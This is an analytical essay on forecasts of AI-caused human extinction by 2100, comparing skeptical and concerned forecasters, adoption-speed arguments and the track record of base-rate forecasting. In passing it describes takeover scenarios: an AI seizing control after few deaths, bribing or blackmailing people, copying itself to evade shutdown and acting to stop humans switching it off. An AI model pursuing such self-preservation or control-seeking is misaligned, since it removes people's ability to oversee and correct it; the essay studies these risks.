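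A persistent danger can wipe out a population that would survive a much worse disaster that struck only once. Imagine 8,000 isolated communities. A single disaster that destroys 90% of them leaves 800, which can grow and resettle the empty land. Now suppose an opponent instead gives each community a 10% chance of destruction every year and prevents anyone from founding new ones. About 41 would be left after 50 years and 3 after 75, and after 100 years there would be roughly an 80% chance that none remained. The 10% yearly rate is invented for illustration.

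An opponent might also change the conditions that make people hard to reach. The skeptics in the 2023 study pointed to remote places such as Iqaluit in northern Canada, a town of nearly 10,000 reachable only by air or sea. Rosenberg and colleagues report that Pascal, on the concerned side, expected an AI to gain power through years of very fast economic growth. By the time it could cause a catastrophe, it might have won enough public support to build a world in which few people lived out of reach, and it would know where those people were.

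In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory argues that an AI could take control after killing very few people, and then cause extinction at any pace. It compares this to the Netherlands in 1940, a country of nine million that surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. On this account, the difficulty of killing everyone matters only after humanity has lost the ability to resist.

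The Dutch case shows how much less durable a state is than its people. It is weak evidence about extinction, because the invaders wanted a working country and nearly all of its inhabitants survived. If an AI acted slowly, humanity might still exist in 2100. Forecasters could then be right to give a low probability of extinction by that date, even though people had permanently lost control of their future.

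### A reason to finish, and the means

The skeptics reply that an opponent like this would need a reason to kill the last survivors. Ike, a skeptic, saw no convincing argument that a superintelligent AI would find it worthwhile to eliminate or even subjugate nearly everyone. Flint thought the AI would have to be either relentlessly determined to wipe out humanity or so mindless that it destroyed almost everything for raw materials. An AI whose only goal was to stop people from switching it off could achieve that long before it had killed everyone.

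Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups about three ways in which AI might cause extinction by 2100. These are the median forecasts.

| Route to extinction by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Humans deliberately use AI to cause it | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI causes it intentionally | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% |

Remote villages are hard to reach whether a person or an AI is giving the orders. Yet the groups' estimates differ by a factor of about 17 when humans supply the motive, and by a factor of 600 when the AI must have its own. This suggests that the groups disagree more about what AIs will want than about how hard it is to kill everyone. The comparison isn't a clean test, because an AI acting for itself might also be more capable than one that people were using.

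In the last row, an AI could make the whole planet uninhabitable, including remote places, while pursuing some other goal, so it would need no motive to cause extinction. The concerned group gave this scenario a 3% chance, while Vermeer thought none of RAND's scenarios could happen by accident.

The skeptics also doubted that an AI would have the physical means to kill everyone. Gus thought an all-out nuclear war with today's weapons was highly likely to kill 60% of humanity but unlikely to kill 99.99%. Even Pascal, when listing the skeptics' best arguments, put the chance of killing everyone with current technology at around 0.1%. The two sides disagreed mainly about future technology. Skeptics expected the logistics to stay enormously difficult, while Riley, a concerned participant, thought causing extinction would be easy and take few resources for a sufficiently advanced civilization.

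Ash added that machines break down and are hard to maintain, so an AI would need much better robots. Quentin, on the concerned side, replied that it could instead bribe or blackmail people into acting for it. That might be enough to start a catastrophe, but it becomes less useful as the catastrophe goes on, because the helpers die too and the survivors have strong reason to refuse. An AI that depended on people to run its power stations and chip factories would also harm itself by killing them. Some skeptics expected this kind of outcome, in which AI brings down civilization but people recover and then either control AI or don't build it again.

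The durability of civilization is a good reason to forecast a low risk of extinction if the AI depends on a working human economy or has no particular interest in the survivors. It is a poor reason if the AI can maintain its own machines and either wants everyone dead or is making the planet uninhabitable. Forecasters can't learn from humanity's record of recovery which kind of AI people will build.

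The forecasts from the 2023 study give a rough idea of how much the skeptics relied on durability. The skeptics' medians imply about a 12% chance that a disaster in which AI killed more than 60% of humanity within five years would lead to an existential catastrophe, while the concerned group's imply about 63%. Both figures are approximate, partly because a slow extinction might never kill that many people in any five-year period. Even if the skeptics had used the concerned group's 63%, their 1% forecast for the initial disaster would have kept their forecast of existential catastrophe to about 0.6%, up from 0.12%.

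## Do institutions and technologies change too slowly for extinction by 2100?

Slow change is a good reason to think AI won't cause human extinction in the next few years. It is a weaker reason for 2100, because some of the longest delays in the history of technology would fit into the 74 years that remain. The argument also works only if an AI has to spread through the economy before it becomes dangerous.

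### From invention to power

The skeptics in the 2023 study expected delays all the way from the laboratory to a catastrophe. Put in order, their argument has five steps:

1. Researchers invent the methods that a dangerous AI would need.
2. Companies turn those methods into products that work reliably.
3. People and businesses start using the products.
4. They reorganize their work around them.
5. They give AI control of things that matter, such as factories, power grids and weapons.

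According to Rosenberg and colleagues, Gus expected the first step to require new conceptual breakthroughs. Flint thought the last step, killing everyone, would require AIs to have "major physical penetration in our lives." Ash added that any weapon invented with AI's help would take time to deploy. Quentin, on the concerned side, said the skeptics' most interesting point was the time needed to integrate AI into the economy.

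The best-documented delays come from the fourth step. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work the IMF (2025) summarizes, found that steam power raised British productivity only after 1830, partly because the industries using it were at first a small part of the economy. The gains from electricity were also delayed, because factories had been laid out around a large central engine that drove every machine through belts, and owners had to redesign them to get the full benefit of electric motors. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, cites the economic historian Paul David's finding that this didn't really happen until after 1914–17. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and US productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s.

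| Technology | Starting point | Large gains begin | Delay | Same delay starting in 2026 ends in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Watt's patent, 1769 | After 1830 | About 60 years | 2080s |
| Electricity | Edison's power stations, 1882 | After 1914–17 | About 35 years | About 2060 |
| Computers | First commercial machines, 1951 | Mid-1990s | About 45 years | About 2070 |

All three delays would end before 2100. A delay as long as electricity's would last beyond 2100 only if it started after about 2065. Delays may also be getting shorter, since Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that people have adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

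The effect on a forecast is easiest to see by separating whether from when:

P(extinction by 2100) = P(AI ever causes extinction) × P(it happens by 2100, if it ever does)

A forecaster who thinks AI has a 10% chance of eventually causing extinction can reach the superforecasters' 0.38% only by assuming that, if AI does cause extinction, there is about a 4% chance it happens this century. That is a very confident assumption, given how these three technologies turned out. Slow change can justify cutting a forecast by half or more, but most of the reduction to 0.38% has to come from other arguments.

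The dates in the table also mark when a technology raised productivity across a whole country, but a technology can be dangerous long before that. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and the United States destroyed two cities with atomic bombs in August 1945. Building the bombs took one government willing to pay for them and didn't depend on millions of businesses adopting nuclear technology.

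### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the best-known recent case for slow change. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, and to spread in much the same way. Narayanan's slides for the essay list something that limits the speed of every stage: researchers crowd around popular ideas, products have to be reliable as well as capable, users need time to learn, and organizations, laws and norms have to change. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn from crashes, whereas a chess program can lose millions of games in an afternoon without harming anyone.

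Faster progress in AI wouldn't change this view much. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should affect anyone's opinion of the thesis, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. An AI that improved its own design would still face external obstacles. Air traffic control, for instance, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, in which each version builds a better one.

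Using this argument to forecast extinction requires assuming, as Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly do, that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. If so, slow deployment delays the danger too. But the speed at which hospitals and law firms adopt an AI hardly matters if it could do enormous harm from inside the company that built it. Narayanan and Kapoor's own case for safety rests mostly on a separate claim, that people can keep an AI under control even if its goals are wrong.

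The AI Futures Project, the group behind the rapid-progress scenario AI 2027, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, so studying cautious ones is misleading. Hospitals have been slow to install AI tools that predict sepsis, but many of their doctors started asking ChatGPT about patients. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which only about 12% of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up one percentage point in a year. The figures probably differ so much because the questions and samples were different, so neither is a solid measure of adoption.

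The AI labs, the government and the military are the adopters that matter most in the AI 2027 scenario. The labs are lightly regulated and better at using AI than anyone else, so the usual delays barely apply to them. This is the strongest part of the reply, because atomic weapons arrived in the same way. But it does not show that automated research would produce an AI that can overcome obstacles outside the lab.

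In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, from November 2025, the two sides jointly describe AI as a normal technology until someone develops "strong AGI", systems that can do virtually everything humans can, but faster and cheaper. They also agree that if this happened within a decade, the result wouldn't be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build such a system in a lab without long feedback from the real world. *AI is not normal technology*, a later reply, adds that gradual early effects don't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. The historical delays are therefore good evidence about the years before strong AGI, when both sides expect little danger of extinction anyway.

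### Two meanings of "nothing unusual happens"

A status-quo prior can mean expecting either today's level or today's trend to continue. The two give similar forecasts if the trend is flat but can give opposite forecasts if it is exponential.

A survey from August 2024, which both sides cite, found that Americans used generative AI in somewhere between 0.5% and 3.5% of their work hours. Suppose the true figure was 2%. If it doubles every *d* years, the share after *t* years is

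2% × 2^(*t*/*d*)

until it reaches the ceiling of 100%. The growth rates in the table are invented.

| What stays the same | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| A gain of one percentage point a year | 7% | 12% | 52% |
| A doubling every ten years | 3% | 4% | 64% |
| A doubling every two years | 11% | 64% | 100% |

Every row describes a world in which nothing unusual happens, but someone who assumes a constant level would think the last row requires a revolution, and someone who assumes a constant trend would think the first row requires progress to stop suddenly. Even the slow doubling looks almost flat for a decade, then covers most working hours within 50 years. A forecaster used to questions that resolve within two years could treat the level as constant for an entire career and rarely lose much accuracy.

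A recent forecast shows how this can go wrong. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes one wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The median expert in that wave predicted that the best AI model would score 14% on a test of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. A new OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems and the leading models had each solved one when the panel made its forecasts. So 14% meant solving roughly one more problem, and the new model solved five in total. With so few problems, the result is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

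Trends can also mislead, because exponential growth always ends. ChatGPT's weekly users doubled from 400 million to 800 million between February and October 2025. At that rate, they would outnumber the human population by early 2028. But it's hard to tell when growth will slow. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that ChatGPT's users had apparently only doubled, from 100 million to 200 million, in the year after its first two months, and took this as a sign that the early rush was over. By October 2025, the number had quadrupled to 800 million.

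The concerned group in the 2023 study mostly extrapolated trends. Xander estimated that AI systems were becoming ten times as efficient every two years, with another tenfold gain from higher spending. Pascal thought that extending the growth in computing power led to "very dramatic conclusions". The skeptics distrusted such extrapolations, partly because the steps after invention follow their own slower trends. That is a fair reason to expect a lag, but if AI capabilities keep growing exponentially, a 20-year lag delays their effects without slowing their growth.

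### Signs from 2025 and 2026

Individuals have taken up AI quickly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies* puts self-reported use of generative AI in the United States at 62% in May 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that generative AI reached mass adoption faster than the personal computer or the internet.

Businesses appear to be adopting AI much more slowly in some surveys than in others. Stanford HAI reports that 88% of organizations use AI. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that only 18% of US firms used it in any part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026, though these firms employed 32% of workers. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing. Among very large firms in finance, information and professional services, 50%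 to 60% used it. Most businesses appear to be at the third step and have barely begun the fourth.

The productivity figures fit that picture. According to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), US output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and has averaged only 1.6% a year since. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, February 2026) reports the more optimistic view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that the economy is entering a "harvest phase", in which earlier spending on reorganization produces gains. Stanford HAI is more cautious, saying that researchers can measure gains within narrow tasks but that the evidence for the whole economy "remains early and mixed".

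The lack of a clear productivity boom does little to support the skeptics, because both sides expected it. AI 2027 also predicted gradual adoption until strong AGI arrives, so the likelihood ratio between its view and Narayanan and Kapoor's is close to one. ChatGPT's popularity doesn't distinguish the two views much either. Participants in the 2023 study seem to have anticipated this, since near-term economic growth was among the questions whose answers would do least to narrow the disagreement between the two groups.

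AI's contribution to AI research is more informative, because the two sides disagree about where it leads. AI Futures Project points out that the labs already use their latest models in their own work, and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2025 that AI wrote 30% of the company's code. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the automation of AI research to keep increasing gradually. AI Futures Project expects that too, but replies that exponential growth is also gradual and can still be extremely fast.

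Participants in the 2023 study also disagreed about whether, by 2030, an AI would write and deploy AI software that was better at writing AI software, without anyone asking it to. Pascal gave this a 75% chance and Ash 10%. Such progress should matter most to someone relying on slow change, because if AI systems begin to do this work well, the first step could speed up enormously while the productivity statistics still look ordinary.

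### Slow to change, quick to react

The skeptics also expected people to respond to danger in time, which seems to conflict with their belief that society changes slowly. James argued that if testers found an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, people would probably step up their work on alignment and other safeguards. But factory owners took more than 30 years to rearrange their machines around a better motor, and it isn't obvious why legislatures would respond faster to a much stranger technology.

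A government can move very fast. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order came three days after the public launch of Fable 5, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export controls. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

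Forecasters hadn't expected anything quite like this order so soon. A LEAP survey that closed on June 10, two days before the order, asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030. The order came close to qualifying, but it didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

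The US restrictions on Anthropic's models are weaker evidence about how a government would respond to an AI that threatens everyone. The government was worried about foreign access, and it lifted the restrictions after 18 days. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its latest model to vetted partners. In each case, though, a known company controlled the model and could cut off its users. An order like this wouldn't stop an AI that had already copied itself onto other people's computers.

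Legislation has been much slower. California's law on frontier AI (the most advanced models) took effect in January 2026, just over three years after ChatGPT appeared. Its requirements include publishing safety frameworks and reporting serious incidents within 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). New York's version, with a 72-hour limit, starts in January 2027. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The state laws would help governments notice a problem, but someone would still have to act on it.

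Slow change and timely response can both be true if

time from clear warning to loss of control > time to notice + time to decide + time to act

It is plausible that institutions and technologies change too slowly for extinction by 2100 if an AI can become dangerous only after millions of businesses reorganize and hand over control. That would take years and produce visible accidents, and stopping it might require only one order to a handful of companies. Superforecasters do expect warnings. Their median forecast in the same LEAP wave was a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. If the dangerous stage then took 20 years, even legislation as slow as California's would arrive in time.

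If the danger develops inside a lab, one of the two expectations could be right and the other wrong. Suppose an AI company goes from the first clear warning to an uncontrollable system in six months. A law that took three years to pass would come too late, and an emergency order would work only if officials knew about the system. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with AI 2027 that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous for this reason. Responding to a danger can also take as long as adopting a technology when both require the same kind of work, such as replacing vulnerable software in thousands of hospitals and power stations.

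The median expert in LEAP gives a 2% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and a 10% chance if progress is rapid. Forecasters on both sides explained that faster progress leaves less time to adapt.

A forecaster shouldn't treat slow change and timely response as independent protections. Suppose a catastrophe requires both that AI becomes dangerous very quickly and that people fail to respond in time, and each seems 10% likely on its own. Multiplying them gives 1%. But if the chance of failing to respond in time is 60% when the danger develops quickly, the probability of both is 6%.

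## How well has forecasting from base rates worked?

Forecasters who start from base rates have done well on political questions that resolve within a year or so. Forecasters have also shown some skill on slow-moving questions up to 25 years ahead. But superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress after 2022. Hardly anyone has a track record at probabilities as low as most extinction forecasts, because checking such low probabilities would take hundreds of similar questions.

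### Teaching people to use comparison classes

The Good Judgment Project looked for talented forecasters and also ran experiments on training. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes four years of these experiments. The project randomly assigned volunteers to a course lasting less than an hour or to an untrained control group. Both groups then chose which questions to forecast out of 100 to 150 a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

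The course taught people to look for reference classes and base rates. It also covered averaging separate estimates, updating on new evidence, using mathematical models and avoiding common biases. Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 10% better than the control group's in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. That's a good result for an hour of training, and because forecasters were assigned to the course at random, it probably caused the improvement.

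It's less clear that base rates were what helped. In the first year, the project also tried a course on scenarios, which taught people to question their assumptions, identify the main causes and imagine the best and worst cases. This approach is much closer to the inside view, but it improved scores by 11%, about as much as the other course.

In the project's fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that cited comparison classes had an average Brier score of 0.17 (on the original scale of 0 to 2, where lower is better), compared with 0.37 for those with no box ticked and 0.49 in the control group. However, forecasters chose when to use comparison classes. They ticked that box for only 580 of 6,714 explanations, and may have done so mostly when a good comparison was easy to find, which could also make a question easier to answer. Forecasts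 that cited "post-mortem analysis" had the worst scores, and Chang and colleagues think this is because people usually do post-mortems after bad forecasts.

Their example of a neglected base rate is the belief, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 13% of the world's countries had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and about 17% of those in the Middle East did. US intelligence agencies called Iraqi weapons programs highly probable, and there is no record that their analysts considered these rates. The 17% rate would have shown them how strong their evidence needed to be, since going from 17% to 95% takes a likelihood ratio of about 95. It couldn't have shown that Iraq had no weapons.

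The best forecasters also moved a long way from their starting points. Mellers and colleagues attribute the project's wins to being faster than its rivals at finding ways to push probabilities toward 0 for events that didn't happen and toward 1 for events that did. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) lists frequent updating among the main predictors of accuracy, along with reasoning ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness. The tournaments are therefore evidence for starting from a base rate and then following the news closely, but much weaker evidence for staying near the base rate when there is little news to follow.

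### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Few long-range forecasts from the past can be graded. Open Philanthropy points out that many were too vague, and that others depend on figures that nobody reliably collects anymore. The forecasts in a small study that Tetlock began in 1988 are an exception. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) graded forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997, covering the following 5, 10 and 25 years.

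Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other actors would openly become a nuclear power. The 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change in 40 places, through secession, war or negotiation. These kinds of change were chosen to be uncommon but not extremely rare, with base rates of 5% to 25% over 25 years.

Tetlock and colleagues compared people's forecasts with those of two simple rules. One always predicted no change. The other gave every case the same probability of change, equal to how often change actually happened over the period, which nobody could have known in advance. These are the average Brier scores, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1.

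| Forecast | No change | Actual base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

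People did better than even a perfectly measured base rate, except on nuclear weapons over five years, so knowing the details of each case helped. Specialists did better than non-experts on nuclear weapons. They gave an average of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. When specialists put the chance above 50%, they were also wrong less often, 23% of the time compared with 45% for non-experts. Expertise made no difference on borders.

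Accuracy fell with time for both borders and nuclear weapons, and errors grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders. Tetlock and colleagues extended these trends and projected that, after just over 50 years, forecasts about borders would be no better than always saying 50%, while the nuclear specialists would still beat that rule after 100 years. These projections rest on only three points in time. Beating 50% is also very easy for rare events, since a forecaster can do it by always saying 1%, without being able to tell one case from another.

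The forecasters sometimes expected too little change and sometimes too much. Over five years, their forecasts of border changes were about three percentage points too low on average, but over 25 years their forecasts of new nuclear powers were about six points too high.

The forecasters tended to underestimate how risk accumulates over time. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance over five years, and expects the risk to stay constant, should give it 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, over 25 years. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more gave a lower long-range forecast than this calculation implied, possibly because they stayed too close to their first number. The XPT superforecasters' median forecasts of human extinction from AI don't show the same mistake, since they rise much faster over time than a constant risk would imply.

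The study was small, and participants spent only about a minute on each country. None of them were superforecasters. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that superforecasters had no track record over such long periods when they made their XPT forecasts.

### The first XPT questions to resolve

The closest test of the people who made the extinction forecasts comes from the XPT. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. These covered AI, climate technology, and biological and nuclear weapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap small enough to be chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

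The equal overall scores conceal a large difference on AI. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
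| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

When each group's forecasts are treated as a hypothesis, the Olympiad result favors the experts' by a likelihood ratio of 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly 4 to 1. If the four results were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65 to 1. But they are far from independent, because faster general progress in AI would raise all four. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is only between 2 and 4. The results are evidence about which group better understood the speed of AI progress, but not direct evidence about which is right about the danger of AI.

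On climate technology, the superforecasters were closer than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

Two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend, did better than the typical individual in either group. They did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change method, but not the trend method.

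### Did the forecasters rely too much on the status quo?

The AI misses look like what a strong status-quo prior would produce, but the climate misses don't. A forecaster who assumed that companies would build almost no machines to capture carbon dioxide would have been much more accurate than either group. So the superforecasters weren't applying the same cautious rule to every technology.

The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both climate technology and AI. This made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on climate technology but less accurate on AI. The experts don't seem to have been better at judging which technology would advance quickly, since they expected more from both. Without the superforecasters' reasoning on each question, it's impossible to tell how much of the difference came from base rates and how much from other doubts, such as the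 XPT teams' view that AI needed new breakthroughs.

Experts also missed, assigning an average probability of only about 25% to the AI results. People who know a field don't always extrapolate its trends, and experts may be especially aware of unsolved problems. People who expect rapid progress in general can also underestimate it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey whose participants came mainly through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a publication about AI. They tended to expect advanced AI fairly soon and to see a high risk of catastrophe, but they underestimated the best score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by about 20 percentage points, partly because they didn't extend the existing trend.

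Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, that year, and AI solved one by November. Alexander adds that some experts don't think the forecasts have a problem. A single 5% event is weak evidence of one, since 1 in 20 of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 5% should happen, and people remember the surprises better than the breakthroughs that never came. But repeated misses in the same direction are much harder to explain as bad luck.

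A forecaster could correct for this and still take an outside view, because the useful base rate for AI benchmarks is probably how fast scores have been rising, rather than how often AI has won a gold medal.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their long-term risk estimates and found correlations close to zero. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would therefore be stronger evidence for the experts (a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1) than a no would be for the superforecasters (99 to 91).

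### Why tiny probabilities are nearly untested

Suppose superforecasters give 0.38% to each of a long list of events, and a critic suspects that the true rate is 3%. If the events are independent and the true rate is *r*, the chance that none of *n* events happens is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. By the usual standard, we can reject the critic's rate once this chance falls below 5%. Rejecting a rate of 3% requires 99 events, none of which happens, and rejecting lower rates requires far more.

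| Rate to reject | Questions needed with no event |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.38% | 787 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The XPT had only 172 questions, and many concerned much more likely events. Testing calibration at very low probabilities also requires questions that are hard in the same way as those about AI. Anyone can look well calibrated at 0.1% by forecasting whether Belgium will invade France next year, but doing well on thousands of such questions would be little evidence of skill at forecasting AI risks. Also, 99 questions about AI disasters wouldn't be independent if they all depended on whether people can control advanced AI.

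Years without a nuclear war are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts of one were. In 1997, Tetlock's nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, compared with 18% for the non-experts. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73 (lower is better). Tetlock and colleagues point out that we'll never know whether the true yearly risk was 5% or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war is 28%.

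They recommend a different scoring rule for disasters, the logarithmic score, which is

−ln(the probability given to what actually happened)

Under the logarithmic scoring rule, as with the Brier score, lower is better. If humanity survives, a forecast of 0.38% scores 0.004 and a forecast of 3% scores 0.030. If humanity goes extinct, the same forecasts score 5.6 and 3.5, and a forecast of 0% scores infinity. Nobody would be alive to calculate scores after an extinction, but the rule could discourage people from putting tiny probabilities on smaller disasters that would leave survivors. It can't make up for the shortage of events to score.

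### Forecasts of exactly zero

Seven of the 163 people who answered the XPT question about human extinction from AI by 2100 put the probability at exactly zero, and six of the seven were superforecasters. For extinction from any cause, five of 157 people answered zero, and all five were superforecasters. The lowest nonzero forecast for extinction from AI was about 1 in 100 billion.

Taken literally, a forecast of zero means that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind, because multiplying prior odds of zero by any likelihood ratio still gives zero. These forecasters probably meant that the risk was too small to be worth a number. In the 1997 study, Tetlock told participants to write zero for anything closer to zero than to 10%, and 65% of the forecasts were zeros. Rounding like this hardly matters for a border dispute, but for extinction, the difference between 0% and 3% is most of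 what the two sides disagree about.

### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

Even a forecaster with a very strong argument for a tiny probability has to allow for a mistake in the argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this point, which the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made in 2010, to the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. In their words, an expert's figure is really "the probability of the outcome occurring, given that their argument is watertight". The calculation may contain a slip, the data may be bad, or an assumption may be false. The full probability is

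P(extinction) = P(sound) × P(extinction, if sound) + P(flawed) × P(extinction, if flawed)

where "sound" and "flawed" refer to the argument. When the first term is tiny, the second makes up nearly all of the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* therefore concludes that the upper limit on the collider's risk depends mostly on the chance that its safety assessment is flawed. It also cites research that found flawed statistical results in one in ten articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Many such flaws wouldn't overturn an article's conclusion, but mistakes are clearly far more common than one in a million, even in elite journals.

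The lowest final forecast among the skeptics in the 2023 study was 0.0001%, or one in a million. Suppose this forecaster was 99% sure of their reasoning and would accept the median skeptic's 0.12% if it was wrong. The possibility of error then adds 0.0012%, twelve times the original forecast. To stay near one in a million, the forecaster would need to be almost certain of the argument, or believe that the risk would be tiny even if the argument were wrong. The XPT forecast of 1 in 100 billion is even harder to defend, because the chance that the forecaster misread the question is surely greater than that.

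The same argument has much less effect on the superforecasters' median. If there is a 10% chance that the reasoning behind 0.38% is flawed, the risk in that case would have to be about 27% to bring the total up to the AI experts' 3%. Someone who already thinks AI is very dangerous might accept 27%, but the possibility of error alone doesn't justify it.

The reasoning behind high forecasts is no less likely to be flawed than the reasoning behind low ones, but allowing for error can change a very low forecast by a much larger factor. If the experts' 3% forecast has a 10% chance of resting on a bad argument, and the risk would otherwise be zero, the forecast falls only to 2.7%. The same chance of error could raise a forecast of one in a million about a thousandfold, if the risk would otherwise be 1%.

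This reasoning can also exaggerate risks. A critic could invent any danger, insist on a 1% chance that the arguments against it are flawed, and then claim that the risk must be substantial. The size of the second term depends on how likely we would think the danger was if those arguments failed, and that estimate needs evidence too.

Even if astronomers and geologists had made a serious mistake, humanity's long survival would still suggest that the risk of natural extinction by 2100 is no more than about 0.09%. A 10% chance of such a mistake would raise the superforecasters' estimate only from 0.0043% to about 0.013%. There is no comparable record for AI, so a forecaster whose argument for a low risk turned out to be wrong would have to choose between figures as far apart as the skeptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%.

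## Do superforecasters change their minds when the evidence is new?

Superforecasters have changed their minds about how important AI will be. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, they raised their forecasts of its impact on society about twice as much as experts did. It's much less clear whether they have changed their minds about catastrophe. In the 2023 study, certain findings would have made the median skeptic about ten times as worried, but the median skeptic thought those findings very unlikely. The AI incidents of 2026 don't match them.

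### When a forecast should stay the same
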